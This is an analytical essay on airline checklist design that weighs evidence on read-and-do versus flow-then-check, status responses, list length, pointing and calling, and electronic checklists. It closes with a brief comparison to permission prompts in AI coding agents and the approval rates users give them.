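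More recent evidence is more limited. Barshi (2021), in *Insight*, wrote that pilots' reports to NASA's voluntary safety database showed an increase in checklist errors. Crews had reached the runway and found the flaps wrongly set, or climbed away and found that the air conditioning units were off. Voluntary reports show that these errors still happen, but a rise in their number can also mean that pilots are reporting more. FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, found that about a third of the deviations from procedures and checklists in its 2024 review occurred on the approach, and named distraction as one cause. Those findings also come from reports, and crews are more likely to report a deviation that had an effect, so reports probably miss most of what Berman recorded.

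An eye tracker would make it easier to tell where pilots look. Barshi, a research psychologist at NASA, says the agency's eye-tracking studies found that pilots don't always look, and that they sometimes look without seeing, or see what they expect. The article doesn't give the rates. Dismukes and Berman had proposed using eye trackers in training to show pilots how long they look at each checklist item. They estimated that pilots need at least about 0.3 seconds to take in information. A shorter glance would therefore be good evidence that the check failed, though a pilot could look for longer and still miss the information.

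Pilots' expectations make a longer glance hard to interpret. According to *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, pilots say in interviews that they usually have a strong idea of what an instrument will show before they look at it. This lets them read it faster and can help them notice a reading that doesn't fit. But it can also make a pilot see "flaps 5" when the handle is at zero, and a recording of the pilot's gaze might look much the same whether the expectation helped or misled.

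Eye tracking is now common in aviation research. *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* cites reviews of 50 and 79 studies, and finds fairly consistent evidence that experienced pilots look around the cockpit in a more organised way than novices. Its own experiment, like much of this research, examines how pilots scan their instruments, in this case during simulated landing approaches. Scanning well on an approach is a different skill from looking before answering a familiar checklist item, and experience could improve the first while weakening the second. To measure the second, researchers would need to record where pilots look between the challenge and the answer, preferably with some items set wrong.

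## Which format makes pilots look: order, wording and length

To get pilots to look at each checklist item, an airline can change the order in which they read and act, the wording of their answers, the number of items, or what they do with their hands while answering. Laboratory experiments support the last change. The arguments about order, wording and length rest mostly on incident reports, cockpit observations, and the judgement of people who write and approve checklists.

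### Reading first or setting first

The FAA's order to its inspectors, which Albright (2018) reprints at length, states that flow-then-check has "a higher inherent risk" of a missed item than read-and-do. In read-and-do, the crew takes the items one at a time in a fixed sequence, each with its own prompt, and the second pilot can object before the first touches anything. In flow-then-check, the pilot first works from memory, and nothing prompts a forgotten step until the crew reads the checklist. The order gives no figures for the difference in risk.

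Degani and Wiener consider read-and-do checklists, which omit a second check, riskier than challenge-response checklists. They warn that a mistake can easily go unnoticed if something interrupts the sequence.

Both arguments can be right, because the FAA is concerned with how often a pilot makes an error, and Degani and Wiener with whether anyone finds it afterward. Suppose a pilot working from memory gets an item wrong once in 100 flights, and running the checklist afterward catches only half of those errors. An error goes uncaught once in 200 flights. Read-and-do has no later check, so it does better only if reading the item first cuts the error rate by more than half.

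A miss rate of one half is close to what Berman saw from the jumpseat, but some of the corrections Berman saw came from ordinary watchfulness, which helps under either format. If the checklist itself catches fewer than half of the errors, read-and-do needs to prevent fewer errors to match the other format. Neither Albright nor Degani and Wiener measured how much a prompt reduces errors, so the dispute still rests on expert judgement.

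Read-and-do probably helps most with items that change on every flight. A pilot who has to move a switch must first find it, which usually means looking at it. But the pressurisation selector on the Helios aircraft was nearly always in automatic already. A pilot challenged on such an item has nothing to move and can answer from habit, whichever format the airline uses.

### What Albright timed

Read-and-do can be faster than a flow followed by the checklist, although pilots often object that it is slow. In timings Albright reports for the 16-item after-start checklist on a Gulfstream G150, a business jet, read-and-do averaged 1 minute 33 seconds and the flow followed by the list averaged 2 minutes 17 seconds, even though the operator had arranged the items to suit a flow. Albright had already found read-and-do faster on three other Gulfstream models, but was qualified to fly them and worried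 about bias, so turned to someone who flew a type Albright knew nothing about.

Albright doesn't say how many runs went into the averages or how much they varied. It is unsurprising that the flow took longer, because the crew using it went through all 16 items twice, at about 4.3 seconds per item on each pass, compared with 5.8 seconds for the single read-and-do pass. Many airlines print only some of the flow's items on the list, which would shorten the second pass and might reverse the result. A read-and-do list, by contrast, has to include every action, which helps explain why Degani and Wiener call such lists time-consuming.

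Elapsed time can also be a poor measure of work. Read-and-do occupies both pilots for the full 93 seconds, or 186 seconds of pilot time. If one pilot did the flow alone and both then ran the list, flow-then-check would take less pilot time as long as the list took under 49 seconds. Albright doesn't give separate times for the flow and the list.

The timings also don't show whether anyone looked. Albright argues that read-and-do moves at the speed of the pilot's hands, whereas after a flow the answers come so quickly that the reader has to hurry to keep up. That is plausible, and Albright offers a small tally in support. Albright recorded several errors in two months on a Gulfstream IV flown with flow-then-check, and none in the following year with read-and-do.

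Albright concedes that one aircraft and three pilots can't settle the question. The person counting also already favoured read-and-do, and pilots who have just changed methods may be more careful for a while. Errors that nobody noticed would also be missing from the tally in both periods. I would treat the result as a reason to run a proper comparison.

Albright also cites better-measured evidence from medicine. Peter Pronovost, a critical care specialist at Johns Hopkins Hospital, wrote a five-step checklist for inserting a central line, a tube that goes into a large vein. Nurses first watched for a month and found that doctors skipped at least one step with more than a third of patients. The hospital then authorised the nurses to stop any doctor who skipped a step, and over the next year the ten-day infection rate fell from 11% to zero. This is good evidence that a list can help experts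 with steps they already know. But the hospital introduced the list and the nurses' new authority together, and it did not compare different orders of reading and acting.

### Why airlines keep the flow

The FAA's order allows inspectors to approve either format for normal checklists and notes that airlines use both successfully. Albright thinks the order should end the argument, partly because it calls for one pilot to read most lists and another to confirm and respond. But a crew using flow-then-check also works this way.

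The order also notes that read-and-do is rigid and keeps the pilots from working on different tasks at the same time. With flows, each pilot can set up part of the cockpit alone, which spreads the work. These advantages mostly disappear in an emergency, when the crew is under stress and has no practised flow. The order therefore tells inspectors to reject flow-then-check for emergency lists unless the airline has substantial evidence that it works.

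The FAA's 2017 circular gives a reason to keep flows that seems stronger to me. It advises airlines to have crews tie a change in the aircraft's configuration to an event rather than depend on a checklist to start it. For example, the crew could lower the landing gear when the aircraft meets the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. If the crew then forgets the checklist, it misses the check but the wheels are still down, whereas under read-and-do it would also forget to lower the wheels.

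Northwest's first officers normally extended the flaps from habit, so a crew that forgot the taxi checklist would usually still have had its flaps out. On Flight 255 at Detroit, the flaps stayed up because the crew missed both the habitual step and the checklist. With read-and-do, missing the checklist alone would have left the flaps up.

Degani and Wiener found that several airlines mixed the formats, using flow-then-check for most checklists and read-and-do for the engine-start, after-takeoff and shutdown lists.

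### "Set", or what the gauge shows

Degani and Wiener found many checklists on which the printed answer was "set", "check" or "completed". They argue that a pilot should instead give the item's actual state or value whenever possible. As an example of the problem, they cite an anonymous report from a crew that almost took off with its landing speeds still set.

Before takeoff, the first officer normally entered the takeoff safety speed in the autopilot. On this flight, it was late, the pilots were tired and rushed, and the autopilot's speed window still showed a landing speed. A white marker on the airspeed indicator was also at its landing position. When the checklist reached thrust and airspeed, the pilots looked at the markers, which seemed to be in their normal arrangement, and the pilot who later reported the incident answered "checked and set". They noticed the mistake only during the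 takeoff run.

The reporter said the pilots did look, but the response "checked and set" let them judge how the markers looked in general without reading a speed. The reporter recommended "what you see" responses, such as "altimeters 30.10", and pointed out that these take no longer to say.

A status response can help because the pilot answering has to find a value, and the other pilot can compare that value with the plan. "Set" gives the listener nothing to compare. The FAA's circular similarly argues that the answer for the autobrake, for example, should name the selected position, because "set" or "checked" makes it harder to confirm that the pilot did the right thing.

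Pilots still have to compare the setting they read out with the one they need. In another report that Degani and Wiener reprint, a crew worked out that its heavy aircraft needed flaps 5 on a 95-degree day, instead of the usual flaps 1. Both pilots acknowledged this. They then set the speeds for flaps 1, moved the flaps to 1 and acknowledged "flaps 1" on the takeoff checklist. Halfway down the runway, the pilot who filed the report realised the mistake and moved the handle to 5.

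The response "Flaps 1" gave the actual flap position, unlike "fifteen" at Dallas or "eleven" at Madrid. Both pilots still missed the error because the usual number sounded right to them. At Dallas, the answer came less than a second after the challenge, which the NTSB thought left little time for the checks it required.

Status responses should therefore work best when the pilot can't predict the answer. A pilot has to read an exact fuel quantity from a gauge, but "down, three green" is the same on every normal landing. The planned flap setting is in between, because it can change between flights but both pilots already know it. A checklist could require separate responses for the planned and indicated settings, although the Madrid crew's final items included something close to that and the first officer said "eleven" for both.

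Degani and Wiener are not quite consistent about what the answer should contain. In their discussion, they call for the item's actual status, but in their closing guidelines, they call for the "desired status". The two are the same when the aircraft is set up correctly, which is nearly always, but when something is wrong, a pilot who gives the desired status hides the error.

The FAA recommends wording the challenge to match the label on the switch or display, so that the pilot knows exactly where to look. Degani and Wiener found that one engine control was called the "master lever", "start lever" or "engine switch" on different aircraft.

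The evidence for status responses consists of incident reports and expert judgement. It is persuasive enough to justify replacing "set" with the actual value where one is available, since the change takes very little effort. But the reports come only from crews that made a mistake and chose to describe it, so they can't show how many errors the better wording would catch.

### Eighty-one items or thirteen

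Degani and Wiener found that checklists for roughly the same part of a flight varied enormously in length. The last column of the table shows how many pre-takeoff items a crew would go through in a day of five flights, which is within the range they give for pilots on short routes.

| Aircraft | Part of the flight | Items | Items over five flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-9-50 at one airline | Engine start, taxi and takeoff | 81 | 405 |
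| Boeing 757 at one airline | Engine start to before takeoff | 50 | 250 |
| Boeing 757 at another airline | Engine start to before takeoff | 13 | 65 |

The DC-9 is an older design, which explains part of its checklist's length. The two 757 checklists are a better comparison because the crews were flying the same type of aircraft. Much of the difference in length between them came from how far each airline relied on the aircraft's computers to report a wrong setting.

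The argument for a long checklist is that a list meant to verify that the crew has configured the aircraft correctly should include everything the crew configures, because an item left off gets no second check. A complete list also reassures managers, and Degani and Wiener remark that an airline's lawyers will always want to include a doubtful item.

Supporters of a short list answer that pilots won't check 81 items carefully several times a day. Pilots at the airline with the DC-9 list worried about poor checklist discipline on short routes. Long lists also tempted crews to set items as they read them. In a nuclear industry handbook cited by Degani and Wiener, Swain and Guttman (1983) recognised that people may be more likely to overlook any given item on a longer list.

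Whether a short list is safer depends on how much more carefully pilots check it and how much of the risk it covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews catch 60% of wrong settings with a 50-item list and 90% with a 13-item list. The shorter list prevents more harm only if its 13 items account for more than two-thirds of the total risk, because 90% of two-thirds is 60%. If length made little difference to how carefully pilots looked, the longer list would almost always be safer.

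Boeing's policy for the 757 was to list only steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation, and to leave out anything the aircraft's alerting system would announce. The Air Transport Association, an airline trade group, recommended much the same. Opponents pointed to Detroit and Dallas, where the takeoff warnings had failed. An airline that removes an item because the alerting system covers it replaces the crew's check with an automatic one, and the crew may not know when the system has failed.

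In its circular, the FAA proposes a compromise called representative items. For instance, if all the engine readings are normal, the crew must have completed the start sequence correctly, so one look at the gauges can replace checking each step. This works when the readings depend on every step. The instrument scan in the In-range flow did not affect any listed item, so a crew could skip it and still find every item correct.

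Airlines also disagree about which items are critical. The FAA's order defines a critical item as one that directly affects safety if a pilot gets it wrong, but people can interpret this differently. Degani and Wiener give the example of the shoulder harness, which some people consider critical. Others think that fastening it is second nature and that forgetting it is very unlikely to cause an accident.

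Checklists can also grow one incident at a time. On one airline's 757s, lowering the landing gear automatically switched on the no-smoking sign, the signal for flight attendants to prepare the cabin. After two landings with attendants still standing in the aisle, the FAA's inspector had the airline make the sign a manual item on the before-landing checklist. This gave pilots another task at one of the busiest times in the flight. Degani and Wiener warn that using the checklist as a "dumping site" for such problems makes pilots take the rest of it less seriously.

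A short list is easy to memorise, which is a weakness. Degani and Wiener think this partly explains why two of the 757 crews skipped their checklists in flight, although fatigue and the short last leg of the day may explain it just as well.

A designer who keeps a long list can still put the critical items first, before an interruption becomes likely. On Delta 1141, the flap item came in the last part of the taxi list, after a delayed engine start. The crew believed they were fourth in line when they began starting the engine, but within 15 seconds the controller cleared them onto the runway, and they hurried through the remaining items. Degani and Wiener recommend checking flaps early and repeating only one or two such items just before takeoff, since a late runway change can require a new setting. Early placement couldn't have helped at Detroit, where flaps were the first item on a list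 the crew never started.

Degani and Wiener favour the shorter approach but admit that its success is hard to measure in daily flying and even harder to defend after an accident. Their evidence combines cockpit observation and judgement. They did not compare how often pilots looked at the items on the 13-item and 50-item lists.

### Pointing at the item

In pointing and calling, a Japanese railway worker looks at a signal or instrument, points at it with an outstretched arm and index finger, and says its name or state aloud. According to *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013), railway staff did this by habit before the railways made it an official procedure, and it has since spread to many other Japanese industries. New York subway conductors have used a version since 1996.

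The best-known figures on pointing and calling come from a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. Flight Safety Australia's *Point it, call it, get it right* reports that volunteers doing a simple task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions with no special precautions. Pointing alone or calling alone reduced the errors, and doing both cut them to 0.38 per 100, a fall of 84%.

That experiment was probably the one Haga and two colleagues published in 1996. According to Shinohara and colleagues, it built on a 1965 study in which people responded to one of five visual signals that appeared in random order. Both studies found that pointing and calling reduced errors. But people have no usual answer to fall back on when signals are random, whereas a flap gauge shows the expected value on almost every flight. The experiments therefore show that the method helps people respond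 correctly to changing signals, which is a different problem from noticing a rare wrong reading.

A later experiment is more relevant to cockpits because it recorded where people looked. Haga (2007), in *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement*, fitted 20 students with an eye tracker and seated them in front of a screen showing a row of seven boxes. A triangle or square appeared for three-quarters of a second in one of the six outer boxes. Another shape then appeared in the middle box, and the student clicked a mouse if the two matched. Half the students, chosen at random, had to point at every shape, while the others had to avoid unnecessary movement. Neither group spoke.

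Each student did 60 trials. The students who pointed looked directly at the box with the first shape in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for those who did not point. They also looked at it longer, for an average of 0.45 seconds instead of 0.37. Both differences were statistically significant.

Haga had made the task easy enough to do without looking straight at the shape, and the two groups scored about the same, at 97% and 98%. The last trial began with an unexpected shape, a triangle with a small gap at its tip, in the box at one end of the row. Haga expected the students who pointed to notice it more often, but only three out of ten did, compared with two out of ten in the other group.

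This is the most relevant result for checklists that I know of from this research. Pointing got people to look, but most still missed something unusual in a familiar kind of shape. Each group had ten students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it gives airlines no reason to assume that a pilot who points at a wrong switch will see that it is wrong.

Other results are also mixed. Shinohara and colleagues had 20 people switch between three rules for judging pairs of digits. When the rule changed unpredictably, pointing at the cue and calling it out made responses faster but no more accurate. In the thesis *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, Kajita (2017) found that pointing and calling still reduced errors under time pressure. However, part of the task involved searching, which pointing may simply have made easier. In Kajita's second experiment, people under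 time pressure seemed to pay little attention to pointing.

Pilots would also be pointing for years rather than one laboratory session, and the gesture could become automatic, as touching the checklist card did for some pilots Degani and Wiener observed.

Albright points at cockpit items too, and credits pointing for the safety record of Japan's bullet trains. Those trains also run on dedicated tracks with automatic speed control, so their record is weak evidence that pointing alone improves safety.

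The recommendations for aircraft go beyond the experimental evidence. Degani and Wiener advise pilots to touch each control or display, because the hand can guide the eye and keep it from wandering. The FAA recommends touch checks for pilots flying alone, where the aircraft allows it, but leaves gestures optional for crews of two. Pointing might also help in a two-pilot cockpit because the other pilot can notice a finger on the wrong switch more easily than a missing glance.

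Pointing also takes time. Shinohara and colleagues warn that people who have to point at many signals may become tired and rushed, which can cause new errors. A crew could probably point at all 13 items on the shorter 757 list, but on the DC-9 list it would have to point 81 times before every takeoff. An airline would do better to reserve pointing for the flaps and a few other critical items.

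## Electronic checklists: what happens when the aircraft does the checking

An electronic checklist gives part of the checking to the aircraft, whereas changing the order, wording or gestures leaves all of it to the pilots. The simplest kind is a list on a screen that shows which items the crew has dealt with. More elaborate ones read switch positions and mark items complete without the pilot's confirmation. Items marked this way are called sensed items.

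### From the card to the screen

According to Degani and Wiener, the paper card's main disadvantage is that it has no pointer to separate completed items from those still to do. The card also can't keep track of an item that the crew skipped and means to come back to.

Some cockpits had partial solutions before they had computer screens. Crews of US Air Force transports used a strip of paper wound between two reels, which they turned to bring the next item under a line. It kept their place but did not record skipped items. One major US airline had a panel on which the pilot slid a plastic cover over each completed item, so only the unfinished ones stayed visible. A talking checklist repeated any item the pilot had not acknowledged, though pilots could miss its voice among the radio calls.

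Early on-screen checklists could generally keep the pilot's place and store skipped items, but one company's device erased the skipped items if the pilot switched to another list before finishing. One manufacturer showed completed items in green, while another used green for items still to do.

### What marking is worth

Swain and Guttman's nuclear industry handbook offers a way to estimate the benefit of marking. For a long written procedure, they put the chance of leaving out any one item at about 1 in 100 if the operator doesn't tick items off, and 3 in 1,000 if the operator does. The chance of at least one omission in a 20-item list is then:

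- without marking, 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%
- with marking, 1 − 0.997^20, or about 6%

A crew running that list on five flights would leave something out on about 63% of days without marking and 26% with it.

These estimates are for plant operators and may be too pessimistic for pilots, since Berman's jumpseat count of omitted, incomplete and wrong items works out at roughly 4 per 1,000. The calculation also treats each omission as independent, although an interruption can cause several items to be missed at once. It also assumes that people tick each item as they do it, but some nuclear operators ticked off several steps together.

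Marking off checklist items guards only against skipping them. The first officer at Dallas who answered "fifteen" with the flaps up had not skipped the flaps item, and would presumably have marked it as done.

### The Rouse experiments

Degani and Wiener summarise two experiments that compared computer checklists with paper ones. In the first, Rouse and Rouse (1980) had a computer bring up the procedure and dim each item once it was done. People made fewer errors and finished sooner with the computer than with paper.

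Rouse, Rouse and Hammer (1982) then used a flight simulator to test a computer checklist that also received information from the aircraft's systems, on both normal and abnormal procedures. Errors again fell significantly, but this time the paper list was significantly faster. The experimenters expected training or a better keyboard to remove the delay. People who work more slowly often make fewer errors, which could explain some of the improvement in 1982. It could not explain the 1980 result, because the computer list was also faster in that study.

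### Two electronic lists in a NASA simulator

NASA then studied how crews behave when more of the checklist is automated. Everett Palmer's *Procedural Error Monitoring and Smart Checklists* starts from Rouse's argument that errors are not bad in themselves, so designers should build systems that detect them and prevent their consequences. Palmer and Asaf Degani programmed two electronic checklists into a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center and compared them with a paper card in the winter of 1990.

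*Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) describes the experiment's set-up and reuses its video recordings. Twelve two-pilot crews from one major US airline trained for a day and then flew a trip of four short flights. Four crews used each type of checklist.

With the manual list, the computer tested each item only after the monitoring pilot touched it on the screen. If the pilot touched "Flaps 25" and the flaps were at 25, the list moved on; otherwise, the item turned amber. With the automatic list, the computer tested every item it could sense, about 70% of the total, as soon as the crew called up the list. Items it found complete appeared in green, and the pilot had to deal only with the incomplete ones and those the computer could not sense, such as whether the crew had notified the cabin.

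With the manual list, the pilot answers before seeing the computer's result, so the two checks have some chance of being independent. The automatic list shows the computer's result first, which gives the pilot less reason to look at the switch.

The automatic list was the quickest to use. Crews with it finished the after-start list significantly sooner than either of the other groups. But the statistical test treated two flights by the same crew as separate observations, and each group had only four crews, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. An experienced pilot in the jumpseat, who could see which list each crew was using, also rated the crews with the automatic list highest for their handling of checklists, procedures and the aircraft. They scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for paper and 3.6 for the manual list.

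### The wrong engine

On the last flight, the experimenters simulated a bird strike. Just after takeoff, an engine fire warning came on for nine seconds and went out. Both engines then ran poorly, but the right one was much worse, with very little thrust and low readings, so shutting down the left engine was a mistake. One of the four crews with paper checklists shut it down, as did five of the eight crews with electronic checklists. All twelve crews landed safely.

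Crews that kept both engines running had discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, conclude that a checklist discourages crews from gathering information if it encourages them to rely on what it shows about a system instead of the system's own indications. They expect the same effect when crews perform the steps from memory. On this view, a highly automated checklist and a well-learned routine have a similar weakness, because both let the pilot finish without consulting the instruments.

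Twelve crews are too few to establish this. Six of them shut down the wrong engine, and if the type of list made no difference, the paper group would still have had at most one of these errors about 27% of the time by chance. Segal points out that the analysis lacked rigorous statistics and looked only at what the pilots said. Its findings also conflict with the ratings of the jumpseat observer, who gave the automatic group the best marks for communication and decision making. And an engine failure tests how a crew diagnoses a problem, but not whether a pilot running a routine list would believe a green mark next to a wrongly set switch.

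For the routine part of the trip, *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) reports evidence of a "potential down-side" to a list designed to monitor everything the crew does and checks. Segal's video coding can't show whether crews with the automatic list inspected less, because it had no category for looking at the switch or gauge that an item referred to. The coders recorded when pilots looked at the checklist display, touched it, pointed at it or pointed out of the window.

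The coders saw that a required touch can easily become perfunctory. Some pilots reached for the display several times during a ten-item list. Others kept a hand hovering over it throughout and moved so slightly that the coders could hardly see the movements on the video. Requiring pilots to acknowledge every item, whether by touch or aloud, does not guarantee that they look at each one separately.

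Segal also worried that the second pilot would see less. Pilots learn a lot from watching a colleague reach for a control. In one incident report, a pilot looked to confirm that the captain's hand was on the correct engine's shutdown control before telling the captain to pull it. An automatic checklist requires fewer touches, so the other pilot has less to notice. It may therefore slightly weaken mutual redundancy, even though the computer adds its own check.

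### How the Boeing 777 list works

Boeing began developing its electronic checklist in the 1980s, after research by Boeing and others found that checklist errors had contributed to many accidents. The version for the 777 was certified in 1996. By early 2001, about 7,000 pilots had trained on it, according to the Boeing paper *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001).

A box on the screen surrounds the current item and moves to the next incomplete one. A sensed item turns green when the aircraft detects the right setting, as on NASA's automatic list. If the pilot has moved the wrong switch, the item doesn't turn green, regardless of what the pilot says. The aircraft senses many switches and selectors but not all, and it can't detect whether the crew has held a briefing, so the pilot has to mark those items complete with a cursor control. The words "checklist complete" appear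 only when every item is done.

Boorman lists 15 errors crews make with paper checklists and the feature of the 777's electronic checklist that addresses each. The table gives the main errors for normal checklists. Its last column is based on Boorman's comparison with a simpler electronic checklist that has no sensors.

| Error with a paper list | What the 777 list does | Works without sensing? |
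|---|---|---|
| Skipping an item | Moves the box to the incomplete item | Yes |
| Losing the place after an interruption | Keeps the place | Yes |
| Moving the wrong switch | Leaves the item unmarked | No |
| Confirming an item that isn't complete | Leaves the item unmarked | No |
| Skipping one list and starting the next | Displays the skipped list | Yes |
| Omitting every list before takeoff or landing | Nothing until the crew next opens the lists | No |

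An electronic checklist therefore protects against rote responses only for items the aircraft can sense. It protects the other items against being forgotten, but a pilot can still mark them complete from habit as easily as saying "checked".

The last row lists the one error that Boorman says the 777 checklist does not prevent. If a crew doesn't open a checklist before takeoff, the screen shows it as unfinished the next time someone looks, which may be during the climb. The electronic checklist would not have helped the Bedford pilots on the ground, because they had stopped using checklists.

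### Replaying old accidents

Boorman argues that the moving box would have stopped the captain of a Continental DC-9 from skipping a checklist item before an accident at Houston in 1996. The captain read the In-range list but missed the item that set the hydraulic pumps to high, and the flaps and landing gear then failed to extend normally. At 500 feet the aircraft was doing 216 knots and warnings were sounding, but nobody called for the landing checklist. The captain took over and landed with the wheels up, and everyone got out safely.

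That argument is convincing if the captain accidentally skipped a line on the card. But a pilot in a hurry could also have marked the item complete without setting the pumps to high. Only a sensed item would have revealed that error, because it would have stayed unmarked until the pumps were on high.

Boorman also considers how an electronic checklist would have affected Northwest 255, whose crew missed the taxi checklist but read items from the next one. When the first officer opened the before-takeoff checklist, the screen would have shown the unfinished taxi checklist instead, with the flap item still incomplete. Boorman thinks this would very probably have prevented the crash. But it would have worked only if the first officer had opened the checklist on the screen. At Madrid, the first officer recited the final items from memory, and a crew with that habit could do the same while the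 screen showed something else.

A sensed flap item would have contradicted the spoken answers at Dallas and Madrid, at least if somebody was reading the list from the screen. But Boorman describes the item as incomplete until the flaps reach the *planned* takeoff position, so it also goes green if a crew enters the wrong position and sets the flaps to match. The crew that needed flaps 5 on a hot day but set its usual flaps 1 could have got a green mark if it had also entered flaps 1 into the computer.

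To estimate the overall benefit, two Boeing employees reviewed accidents to two-pilot airliners from late 1978 to 2001. They looked through several hundred and studied 81 in detail. For each one, they estimated the probability that a checklist error had occurred and the probability that an electronic list would then have prevented the accident, and multiplied the two. An accident with a 60% chance of a checklist error and a 50% chance of prevention would count as 0.3 of an accident saved. They did this for three designs:

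| Design | Estimated accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Keeps the place, but has no sensing or link to the alerting system | 8.3 |
| The 777 list | 15.2 |
| The 777 list plus an alert if the crew has not finished the takeoff or landing list | 19.5 |

On these figures, a list with no sensors provides more than half the benefit of the 777 list. The proposed alert would prevent another 4.3 accidents by covering cases where the crew never opens a list, which seems a lot for one extra feature. However, the totals include emergency lists, where the 777 also helps by automatically selecting the right checklist.

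One of the two analysts taught pilots to use the 777 checklist and the other was an expert in its design. Boorman acknowledges that they "were not unbiased". They counted the accidents each design might have prevented but not any it might cause, so the analysis could not show whether Boeing had met its goal of avoiding new kinds of error. The ranking of the three designs is probably more reliable than the numbers.

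### Trusting the mark instead of the switch

In a safety report that Degani and Wiener reprint, an airliner leaving San Diego failed to pressurise, and the tower passed on word that a hatch seemed to be open. The captain recalled the stored messages on the aircraft's alerting display, which showed two open doors. The crew had cleared the screen before engine start while testing the fire warnings, as their training required, and had then taken the empty screen as evidence that the doors were closed. The pilot who wrote the report had believed that any message that still applied would reappear automatically, and found that several colleagues believed the same.

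The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic Checklists* (2000) raises a similar objection to sensing every item. Pilots build awareness of the aircraft's state by scanning its controls, and they may scan less if they know the computer senses everything. The guidance also notes that sensing catches some errors pilots miss and leaves them fewer items to check. The regulator recommended mixing sensed items with items the crew enters, and thought some items could be worth leaving to the pilot even where the aircraft could sense them.

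A rough calculation suggests that the reply is stronger than the objection for most items. Suppose a list has 20 items, each equally likely to be wrong, and a crew using paper misses half of the wrong settings. Suppose also that the aircraft senses 14 of the items, the same 70% share as in the NASA study, and does so perfectly. If the crew still misses half of the errors in the other six, 15% of all wrong settings get through, compared with 50% on paper. Even if the crew stopped checking those six, only 30% would get through.

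If the unsensed items carried more than half of the risk, however, a crew that stopped checking them would do worse than one with a paper card. The danger is greatest if pilots get used to a mostly green screen and hurry through the few items they must check themselves. The NASA studies give some reason to worry about this but don't measure it.

Sensors also fail, and the pilots may not know when. If the aircraft wrongly marked one bad setting in 1,000 as correct, a crew that relied completely on the mark would still miss far fewer errors than one that checked by eye and missed half. But this assumes that the sensor's faults are independent of faults in the aircraft's other protections. If the checklist and the takeoff warning got the flap position from the same faulty source, the checklist could show a green mark for wrongly set flaps while the warning horn stayed silent.

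Designers also have to decide whether the checklist marks an item complete when the switch moves or when the system responds. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority, a list that senses the system gives the most accurate feedback, since it shows whether the change has happened. But some systems respond slowly, and a pilot who sees an unmarked item may move the switch again and undo the first action. A list that senses only the switch avoids this delay, but could mark a pump as on when the pump has failed. Some manufacturers accept this risk, reasoning that the warning system should report the failure.

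Other choices affect how much the crew still has to think. Removing completed items from the screen makes it tidier but hides what the crew has done, whereas changing their colour keeps them in view. Designers can also make items completed by the crew look different from those completed by sensing, but pilots then have one more symbol to learn. According to the guidance, a short delay between items could stop pilots rushing, though small delays can feel long under stress.

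If a fault requires an action that must wait until just before landing, the 777 automatically adds that action to the approach or landing list, so the crew doesn't have to remember it. But according to the guidance, a crew may run the familiar list out of habit and not notice the extra line.

The regulator's advice is based mostly on informed opinion. For *Development of Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic Checklists*, Nicholls and Leathley (2000) collected more than 140 possible benefits and hazards from a workshop, incident databases, simulator sessions and flights. They relied largely on judgement for questions about how pilots interact with the list, because experiments were usually impractical. They add that crews who come to see the system as highly reliable and practise handling its errors less will be less prepared when it goes wrong.

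### Later aircraft

Manufacturers have differed on how much of the checklist to put on the screen. On the early Airbus A320, the computer displayed only the critical items for takeoff and landing and cleared each one when it was done. Crews ran the other normal checklists from paper. Airlines could not change the A320's electronic lists, but they could edit the 777's or add new ones, so the balance between items the aircraft senses and items pilots enter depends partly on the airline.

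Boeing has kept a dedicated checklist display on the newer 787, and Airbus still presents procedures through its central monitoring system. The basic division of labour between pilot and aircraft has also lasted. Burian (2006) noted in *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation* that no civil aircraft yet used checklists whose steps the automation carried out itself. Researchers have since tried such checklists for fault handling in simulators. With them, the pilot would supervise both the action and the check.

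Screen size remains a practical limit, because a display typically holds far fewer lines than a printed page and even a short paper list can run to several screens. Although the problem persists, the UK Civil Aviation Authority withdrew its electronic checklist guidance in November 2026, having already noted that European rules had made parts of it out of date.

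## Permission prompts in AI coding agents: how often people catch a dangerous action

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model writes and changes software on a user's computer. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug. The model chooses an action, the surrounding program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that run to hundreds of steps, in which the agent has the same access to files as the user.

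Many agents stop before some of these steps and ask the user to allow them, a request called a permission prompt. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does this before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network (*Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code manual). The user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask about that kind of command again. Most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

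A permission prompt comes before the action, as in a read-and-do checklist, but a click on "yes" doesn't show that the user checked the command, just as a pilot's "set" doesn't show that the pilot checked the item. The commands vary, so a user can't memorize them the way a pilot memorizes the landing gear response "down, three green", but the right answer is nearly always "yes".

### What a 97% approval rate can show

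In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which means the refusal rate had fallen by more than half. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, and the mix of users and commands may have shifted between March and August.

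Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands were probably safe. The rate alone can't show that users approve by reflex, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake will still approve 99.9% of them.

The company also compares these prompts with the plans Claude Code can present for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of those plans, so they clearly read some of what the agent shows them. However, a user can reject a safe plan because they wanted the job done differently, and plans are also longer, rarer and easier to understand than commands. The gap between 39% for plans and 3% for prompts therefore reflects more than differences in attention.

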